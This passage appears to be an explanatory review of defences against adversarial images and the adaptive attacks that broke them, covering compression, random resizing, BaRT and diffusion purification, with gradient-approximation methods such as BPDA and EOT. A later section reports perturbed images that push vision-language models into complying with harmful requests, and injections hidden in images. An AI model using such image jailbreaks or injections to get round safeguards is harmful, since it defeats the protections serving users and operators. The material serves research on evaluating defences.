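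The idea has also spread beyond images. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) applies it to malware detection. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, replaces each measurement of the traffic, such as a packet size, with the median of itself and the measurements on either side of it in the list. Six different classifiers then vote on the result. In an image, an isolated spike is suspicious because neighbouring pixels usually show the same object. The analogy with traffic data is loose, because neighbouring measurements in the list may record quite different things, and a spike in one may be what distinguishes an intrusion from normal use.

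## Transforming images before classification: compression, smoothing, quilting and random resizing

An input transformation g alters every image x, whether or not it looks suspicious, and the classifier f sees only the altered version, giving the prediction f(g(x)). Feature squeezing, by contrast, uses the simplified copy only for comparison and returns the prediction on the original. With an input transformation, the operator sets no threshold and rejects no images, but every legitimate image loses some detail.

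The best-known case for transforming photographs before classification comes from two papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Attacks described in another paper that year reduced the accuracy of both defences to zero.

### Five transformations, from cropping to quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five transformations g on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Cropping and rescaling cuts out 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels, each about 16% of the picture, enlarges them to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. The attacker calculated the perturbation for particular pixels, so moving and stretching it should disrupt it. Guo and colleagues also tried rounding to three bits, as in feature squeezing, and JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100.

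JPEG compression discards fine patterns. Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, describe the steps. The encoder converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, which measure how much of each pattern, from flat to finely striped, the block contains. It then divides each coefficient C by a step size Q and rounds the result, so that decoding returns

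Q · round(C/Q).

Standard JPEG uses larger rounding steps for fine patterns, because people barely notice their loss. A small perturbation to a coefficient disappears if the coefficient rounds to the same value with and without it. When no pixel changes by more than ε, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε, so Zhang and Gao choose a step of 16ε for the coefficients that carry most of the original picture. As with bit-depth reduction, a value close to a rounding threshold can still change by a whole step. For a change of one brightness level out of 255, their rule gives a step of 16. For the usual limit of 8/255, it would give a step of 128, which would also erase much of the picture. The basic trade-off with JPEG is that lower quality removes more of the attack but reduces accuracy on clean images.

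Total variance minimisation drops half of the pixels at random, then looks for a smooth image that agrees with the rest. Let M be 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel dropped. The restored image z minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and λ is 0.03. The total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. In a row of pixels 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, the differences add up to 0.2, and lowering the one bright pixel to 0.2 brings them to zero. A real edge is harder to smooth away because many pixels on either side of it would have to change.

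Image quilting rebuilds the incoming image from small patches of other images. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training images. For each patch of the incoming image, the system substitutes the most similar patch in the collection or, in some experiments, a random one of the ten most similar. It then joins the overlapping patches along the least visible seams. Every pixel of the result comes from a clean image, but the attacker can still influence which patches the search returns. Zhang and Gao describe both quilting and total variance minimisation as time-consuming.

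### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence that adds little computation and doesn't require retraining the classifier. It enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size r between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331 pixels. An image of size r can occupy (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 possible patterns across the 32 sizes. On 5,000 images that four ImageNet networks had all classified correctly, accuracy with the random layers added was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

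Xie and colleagues entered the method in a public contest at the NIPS 2017 conference, placing it in front of an adversarially trained network. The contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), lists it second among 107 defences. Across 156 attacks, the entry classified 92.4% of the images correctly, compared with 77.3% for the same kind of network without the random layers. The contest version averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns per image.

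### Results against attackers unaware of the transformation

Guo and colleagues measured distortion as the normalised L2 distance, ‖x − x′‖₂/‖x‖₂, averaged over the images. They used four untargeted attacks: FGSM, its iterated version (I-FGSM), the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, and DeepFool, which moves an image step by step towards the nearest class boundary. The attacker sometimes had full access to the network but never knew that images were transformed before classification.

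The first tests used an ordinary ResNet-50, an image network that classified 76% of clean images correctly. It classified 40% to 60% of the attacked images correctly after cropping, and 30% to 40% after total variance minimisation or quilting. Quilting worked almost as well against stronger attacks as against weaker ones, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

Guo and colleagues trained new networks on transformed images, because the ordinary network had trained on cropped pictures but never on quilted or smoothed ones. Most attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 failed against the new networks. Quilting stopped 80% to 90% of them, even at a distortion near 0.08. The best system combined cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4. Its accuracy was 75.10% on clean images and between 70.37% and 71.52% under the four attacks, at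 a distortion of 0.06.

The results were much weaker when the attacker had the retrained network itself. These are the accuracies at the same distortion, next to a rival method that trains a network on adversarial examples made with several networks:

| Defence | Clean images | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
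| Total variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

With quilting, a retrained ResNet-50 scored 64% to 66% against attacks computed on the ordinary network. This fell to between 31% and 40% when the attacker had access to the retrained network but did not know about the quilting. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did worse than the other three transformations in this setting. Guo and colleagues point out that the comparison with adversarial training isn't quite fair to either side, because their transformations were kept secret from the attacker, while the adversarially trained network had already learned from FGSM examples.

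The perturbations that Xie and colleagues tested were fragile. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of the network Inception-v3 to zero, but random resizing and padding raised it to 96.9%. In a test on 500 images, enlarging the picture from 330 to 331 pixels was enough to restore accuracy to 97.8%. FGSM did more damage, lowering the randomised system's accuracy to 52.4% with a budget of 10/255.

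Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew the range of sizes and positions but not which ones would be chosen at random. This attacker looked for images that fooled the network under 21 fixed patterns at once. Accuracy on Inception-v3 fell to 81.3% against DeepFool, 62.9% against Carlini–Wagner and 32.8% against FGSM. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

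### Obfuscated gradients

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. They thought a median filter was probably weak because gradients pass through it and every standard attack still works. Quilting chooses between discrete patches, and total variance minimisation solves an optimisation problem, so neither has an easily computed gradient. Randomness forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works for a distribution of altered images, which is harder than fooling the network on a single image.

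Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner answered this argument in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients when its design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Gradients "shatter" when an operation such as rounding makes them zero, undefined or wrong. They become stochastic when each run uses fresh random numbers. They can also vanish or explode in very long computations. In each case gradient-based search fails, but adversarial examples may still exist just as close to the original image.

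Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attackers without access to the system do better than those with full access, unlimited distortion fails to bring accuracy to zero, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, and allowing more distortion does not raise the success rate. Xie and colleagues' published results show the first sign, since one-step FGSM hurt their defence more than the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack did. This is not conclusive, because Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, while FGSM uses all the distortion it is allowed.

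Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value the network receives with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' own white-box attack, but only 67% against images made for a different network. An attacker with less information should not do better, so this gap suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues used a more suitable attack and reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone.

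### Approximating the missing gradient

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A transformation meant to preserve the picture must satisfy g(x) ≈ x, so its derivative should be close to that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards to get the real prediction, but pretends on the way back that it did nothing:

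∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂).

In other words, the attacker computes the gradient of the unprotected classifier at the transformed image and applies it to the untransformed one.

Take an image of one pixel with value 0.45, rounded to three bits, and a classifier that changes its label at 0.5. The pixel rounds to 3/7, or 0.429. Because rounding makes the true gradient zero, an ordinary attack goes nowhere. The classifier itself does have a slope at 0.429, and it points upwards, towards the boundary. The attacker follows that slope in steps of 0.02:

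| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.429 | Original |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.429 | Original |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.429 | Original |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.571 | Changed |

The first two steps change nothing that the classifier can see, but they bring the pixel within reach of the rounding threshold.

If the transformation g is not close to the identity, the attacker can substitute any smooth function that resembles g, but should do so only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the transformation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times weaker. Backward-pass substitution makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

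For random transformations, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of attacking one random draw t, the attacker optimises the average over the distribution T from which the defence draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and a sample of n draws gives an estimate:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Suppose the defence randomly adds −0.1, 0 or 0.1 to a pixel that starts at 0.35, and the boundary is again at 0.5. An attacker who prepares only for +0.1 can stop at 0.41, which fails on the other two draws. An attacker who averages over all three draws continues to 0.61 and succeeds every time. Randomness forces the attacker to make a larger change, 0.26 instead of 0.06, but does not prevent the attack. The attacker doesn't have to try every random pattern, because drawing a fresh sample at each step is enough.

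### What happened to the two defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked each of the five transformations. They used EOT against cropping, and BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation and quilting required both techniques. They first reproduced the published result, in which the strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at a normalised L2 distance of 0.01. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the same distance, a sixth of the distortion in the table above. The attack was targeted, and every image received the wrong label they had picked at random.

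"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack random resizing and padding, changing each pixel by at most 0.031. An image counted as a success only if it fooled the system ten times out of ten. Accuracy fell to 0%, from 32.8% under the strongest earlier attack, and every targeted attempt again succeeded. The earlier attack had a larger limit of 10/255 (about 0.039), but according to the paper it overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns.

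These two defences were among nine accepted at ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed resistance to an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the other partially. Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, rebuild the image with a generative model.

Guo and colleagues measured their defences against attackers unaware of the transformation, and the new attack does not contradict those results. But they had set out to find transformations that would still work against an attacker with information about the defence. The new attack disproved their prediction that randomness and non-differentiability would hinder such an attacker. They had left attacks designed to overcome these properties to future work.

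After corresponding with Guo's team, Athalye and colleagues added a note that the defence might be stronger if the attacker lacked full details of the quilting process. The operator might keep the collection of patches secret, for example. MagNet gives some reason to doubt that this would help, since attackers defeated its hidden autoencoders by training their own, and anyone can collect a million patches from public photographs.

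### Larger random mixtures

A natural response was to use far more randomness. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined 25 transformations, each known to be weak on its own, including noise, colour changes and reduced colour precision. For each image, their system, BaRT, applies several randomly chosen transformations in random order, with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of ways to choose k transformations out of n in order as n!/(n − k)!. Choosing ten out of 25 gives about 12 trillion possibilities, before counting the random settings.

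NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a blog post about the work, reports these accuracies on ImageNet, where "top-5" means that the right label is among the network's five best guesses:

| System | Clean, top-1 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
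| BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues describe this as up to a 24-fold improvement on earlier work. That figure comes from dividing 36% by 1.5%, so it is large largely because the earlier result was very weak. Still, they tested BaRT against both BPDA and EOT, with 40 random draws per gradient, and targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. NVIDIA also counts the computing time an attacker needs in BaRT's favour. The defence took a few hundred milliseconds per image, while the full set of attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of NVIDIA's DGX machines. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument. They hold that a defence is no more robust than another if attacks on it take ten times as long but succeed equally often.

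Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA attack in the original evaluation had been weak. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used its gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, since the original code was not public, and tried other sources of gradients. They used Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and EOT throughout:

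| Source of the gradients | Accuracy, nearly all BaRT transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Mostly trained imitations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity function | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

The imitation networks did worse than treating the transformations as if they changed nothing. One reason is that each network can move information by only about ten pixels, so it cannot reproduce a crop, which shifts parts of the picture much further. The networks had also trained on untouched images, whereas in BaRT each transformation receives the output of the one before. In a chain of several transformations, one bad gradient can ruin the whole estimate.

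BaRT's transformations might have been poorly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the best random defence they could. They took 33 differentiable transformations and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly each was applied. The defence's accuracy was 89.04% on clean Imagenette images and 70.79% under the usual EOT attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, only reduced accuracy to 85.46%, even with EOT added, so the defence would have looked excellent if testing had stopped there.

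Sitawarin and colleagues' own attack lowered accuracy to 6.34%. Standard EOT calculates a loss for each random draw and averages the gradients, which may point in different directions. Their attack instead averaged the network's raw class scores over the draws, then used the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the right class as the loss, which made the gradients less noisy. It also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combined several running averages of past steps. The running averages alone lowered accuracy to 23%, while the other changes together lowered it to 51% without them. The defence had therefore relied on noisy gradients, and its trillions of combinations gave little protection against an attacker who reduced that noise.

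Adversarial training did better on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 figures use a budget of 8/255:

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0% | 95.10% | 0% |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry's method) | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |

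The random transformations therefore gave some real protection on CIFAR-10. Combining them with adversarial training helped little on Imagenette, probably because the training used 50-step attacks, while the attack keeps improving for more than a thousand steps.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared four months later, still calls BaRT one of the few defences that had held up against attacks tailored to it. The retest used a reconstruction of BaRT and ten classes instead of a thousand, so it does not give a new figure to replace the 36% on ImageNet. But it shows that the method used to obtain that figure can overstate accuracy by a factor of two, which makes the original claim hard to rely on.

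### Preprocessing built to resist both techniques

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, acknowledged that defences based on hiding gradients had failed so far and tried to improve them. The simplest form of the BPDA attack assumes that the transformation g barely changes the image, so g(x) ≈ x. They observed that a defence only needs the classifier f to predict the same label, f(g(x)) = f(x), even if g changes the image a lot. They therefore looked for a random transformation that preserves the prediction, moves the image far from the original and has no gradient.

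Their main design first applies a version of JPEG compression adapted to neural networks, which supplies the missing gradient. It then divides the image into a grid and randomly stretches or squeezes the cells, which moves most of the pixels. By their measure, this changed images nearly six times as much as total variance minimisation did, but the classifier still classified 95% of clean images correctly.

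A grid-based defence was tested on 100 ImageNet images against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and combined BPDA with EOT. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 7% of images, and accuracy was 58%. The attack success rate was 9% for a second design, which used random resizing and padding instead of the grid. Against resizing and padding alone, the same attack succeeded every time within 50 rounds.

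Qiu and colleagues then broke both designs themselves. Their attack ignores the compression, runs EOT on the random distortion alone, and checks after each round whether the result also survives compression. After 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours, the attack produced the chosen label for about 90% of the images. Qiu and colleagues consider it impractical, but most of that time went on the last few images. Against the grid design, the attack succeeded on half of the images after 59 rounds, or about seven minutes at the same pace. Applying the compression three times kept the attack's success rate below 50% for all 10,000 rounds.

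The later retest of BaRT suggests a more direct attack. Stretching a grid is differentiable with respect to the pixel values, so an attacker could compute exact gradients through the distortion. Only the compression would need a substitute, and the identity function approximates it reasonably well.

### Transformations for vision-language models

Researchers now test the same transformations on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. A user can attach a perturbed image to a harmful request, and the image makes the model more likely to comply. Mild compression stops some of these attacks almost completely. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), a new attack of this kind succeeded 92% of the time on the model Qwen-VL without any defence. The rates changed as follows when the operator transformed the image first:

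| Transformation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% |
| Blur, 3×3 | 9% |
| Resizing to 90% | 10% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 91% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 19% |
| Colour shift of +10% | 85% |
| Colour shift of −10% | 16% |

Much as in the early results on classifiers, the perturbation tolerates weak random noise, but recompressing the picture or resizing it slightly destroys its structure. The attack was also static, as in those results, because the transformations came after the attacker had finished.

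An attack's success rate needs to be compared with the rate for a clean image, because some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) tested an older image attack on the model InstructBLIP. On one set of harmful requests, JPEG compression at quality 90 lowered the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 60.8%, slightly below the 62.1% for a clean image. Compression removed the attack's whole effect, but the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. On another set, the rate fell from 73.7% to 66.7%, compared with 56.3% for a clean image, so more than half of the attack's effect remained.

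Image transformations are less effective against attacks designed to transfer between models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 43% across eight models without a defence and 29% after JPEG compression. Purifying the images with a diffusion model instead lowered the rate to 26%. Compression cut the rate from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o, but only from 99.6% to 74.4% on the open model OpenFlamingo. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found that random resizing and padding, small rotations and JPEG compression all weakened an injection hidden in an image, but none stopped it.

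EOT has been less useful to these attackers than it was against image classifiers. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) added it to existing attacks and then compressed the images. One of these attacks, M-Attack, succeeded 38% of the time on average, both with and without EOT. These attackers compute their perturbations on a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. Differences between the two models may limit the attacks more than compression does, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker with full access to the target.

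Compression is least effective against attacks that do not consist of faint pixel noise. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images and instructions, using a diffusion model to make changes that are not limited to a small perturbation budget. Even JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly degrades a picture, left the attack's success rate at 90% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST. The corresponding rates for clean images were 23% and 14%. Bit-depth reduction and random noise left the attack's success rate at 98% or more on both models.

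## Rebuilding images with generative models

Blurring or recompressing an image destroys fine detail regardless of what the image shows. A generative model trained on many clean images has learned what natural images look like, so it might be more selective. Natural images are a tiny subset of all possible pixel patterns. This subset is often called the data manifold, and the theory is that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off it. Purification aims to move the image back to the nearest natural one, removing the perturbation while keeping the content. MagNet's autoencoders were a simple early version of this.

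The generative model trains only on clean images, so the defence isn't specific to one kind of attack. But it assumes that adversarial images lie off the manifold of clean images and that an attacker cannot control how the model rebuilds an image.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, uses PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so gives every image a probability. The defence searches close to the incoming image for a more probable one, choosing pixel values one at a time, and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10, they claimed 46% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, about 8/255. They thought an attack through the whole system was impractical because gradients vanish in such a long computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* avoided this problem by substituting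 a simpler gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. For each input, it searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead. Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST and found adversarial images on the generator's manifold, the set of images it can produce. These images look like the original digit, but the classifier gets them wrong. A perfect search would return them unchanged, but the real search often returns a slightly different image, which made the attack fail. A second attack, using substitute gradients, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy is therefore partly due to the imperfect search.

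### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the random noise added in varying amounts to clean images. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure, which starts partway through the process with a noisy copy of the incoming image.

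Time t runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise. The defender chooses a time t* and computes

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The model then works back from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which images at that noise level become more probable. The process moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier sees only the final image.

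For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1, which means 100 denoising steps. With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.9, so the noisy image is roughly 0.95x + 0.32ε. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale the attacker's budget of 8/255 is 0.063. The typical noise on each pixel is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make.

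More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow more alike as t increases. They also bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s.

Here εₐ is the adversarial perturbation, γ(t*) grows with the amount of noise, C_δ depends on the image size and δ, and C_s depends on the size of the score. The last two terms describe the content lost in purification, and they grow with t*. The first term, the size of the attack, does not shrink as t* grows, so the bound does not describe the removal of the perturbation.

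The first result also doesn't establish how alike the distributions are at t* = 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them by the full budget, the perturbation has a length of about 3.3 in the noisy image, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A network that responds to that direction can still detect the perturbation easily, even though it is invisible among the noise.

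Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured the trade-off by varying the noise from 30 to 300 steps of a 1,000-step schedule. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images fell throughout, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset. They averaged gradients over 20 random runs and scored one purified copy of each attacked image. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier using DiffPure scored 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% under attack. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same design, without extra training data, scored 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, three classifiers using DiffPure scored between 40.93% and 44.39% under attack.

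A static attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier barely lowered its accuracy, leaving it at 89.58%. DiffPure also did well against an unfamiliar attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a classifier trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

The adaptive tests depended on a gradient that is hard to compute, because ordinary backpropagation stores every denoising step and takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

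In one experiment, they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence. The result calls for caution, because it could equally mean that randomness had made the attack's gradients unreliable, a concern that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also raises. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the robustness mainly to the randomness, not to removal of the perturbation.

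### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can backpropagate directly through a shorter version of the purifier. The finished adversarial image still has to fool the full version. Under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that averaged 20 runs at each step, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same attack used adjoint gradients.

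They also retested GDMP, a purifier that guides each denoising step back towards the incoming image to preserve its content. Its accuracy was 75.59% against an attack with substitute gradients, but 24.06% against the surrogate process. Without guidance it was 38.44%. A different form of guidance raised clean accuracy to 93.75% but cut accuracy under attack to 6.88%, presumably because it restored the perturbation along with the image.

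Gradient substitution is a poor test of diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that these purifiers alter even clean images considerably, so an attacker cannot treat them as if they changed nothing. The paper also finds that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent direction.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saved memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing one denoising step at a time during backpropagation. It also added a loss that pushes the partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same time t, so the attack gets a signal from the middle of the denoising chain as well as the end. Accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. For a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, WideResNet-70-16, *ADBM* (2024)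 reports that DiffPure has 45.83% accuracy when the attack uses full gradients, compared with the original claim of 71.29%.

These results agree fairly well, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* also used exact gradients and obtained 62.11% on the smaller classifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute such gaps to errors in the attack code. For example, if the code rounds the time t differently when it recomputes a step, the gradient is for a slightly different calculation, and the errors build up over 100 steps. After correcting these errors and averaging 128 runs, they obtained 48.05%. They also report that *DiffAttack* still used the adjoint method on DiffPure. If so, its extra loss may have compensated for poor gradients.

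### One copy, ten copies or a vote

DiffPure adds fresh noise on each run, so a classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. An evaluation that scores only one purified copy of each image depends partly on chance. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that such an evaluation also understates the risk from attackers who submit the same image again.

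Kassis and colleagues therefore purified ten copies at every step of the attack and counted a success as soon as the classifier got one of them wrong. They also tested a majority vote, in which the system classifies several purified copies and returns the most common label. The table compares tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Gradients | Runs averaged | Scoring | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
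|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 20 | One copy | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | 20 | One copy | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | Memory-saving, with extra loss | Several | One copy | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 128 | One copy | 48.05% | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | 20 final copies, one error is enough | 30.86% | 35.16% |
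| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | Ten copies per step, one error is enough | – | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10 | Majority of ten | – | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 128 | Majority of 128 | – | 47.72% |

Better gradients account for the fall from about 70% to the high forties, and the scoring rule accounts for most of the further fall to 17.19%. That last figure is a harsh measure because an attack of 100 steps gets up to 1,000 chances to produce one error, and a single purified copy is wrong about 11% of the time even without an attack. The clean accuracy of 89.06% comes from one copy per image, so part of the gap between the two figures is due to chance. The vote allows a fairer comparison because it uses ten copies for both figures, 91.02% on clean images and 39.45% under attack.

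The appropriate rule depends on the service. Someone trying to get a picture past a spam filter can resubmit it as often as they like, so one error by the filter is enough. A system that uses voting, or that blocks a user after a few failures, is harder to beat. Voting over more copies raised accuracy from 39.45% with ten copies to 47.72% with 128, even though the attacker also averaged over more runs.

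Voting was less effective on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and eight copies, the WideResNet-50-2 classifier scored 29.69%, well below the 44.39% first claimed for a single copy.

Kassis and colleagues also tested whether diffusion purifiers require special attacks once the gradients are right. One such attack, by Wang and colleagues, concentrates on the purification runs that are easiest to fool. Under a majority vote of ten runs, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP it did worse than the standard attack, leaving accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.8%. Kassis and colleagues explain that the standard attack is enough because the denoiser is itself a neural network, and an attacker with accurate gradients can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong.

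### Smooth changes outside the budget

Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and the added noise hides much of the resulting fine pattern. Kassis and colleagues built another attack from learned filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the changes spread smoothly across the image. The attack has no per-pixel limit, but it must keep the image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

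This attack defeated DiffPure even with a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, with 128 copies per image, accuracy fell to 2.73% for the smaller classifier and 3.13% for the larger one. On ImageNet, with eight copies, it fell to 0% for all three classifiers. These numbers are not comparable with those in the table, because the attacker may change a pixel by more than 8/255. But they suggest that purification can't handle every attack that leaves an image looking natural. A smooth change of contrast or texture may leave the picture close to the manifold, in which case the purifier would probably not undo it.

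### Newer purifiers

Lee and Kim followed their attack with an improved defence. It purifies each image eight times in a row, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two, and combines ten such runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.84% to 55.82% under their own attack. Each run takes 470 denoising steps, so all ten take 4,700, compared with 100 for DiffPure.

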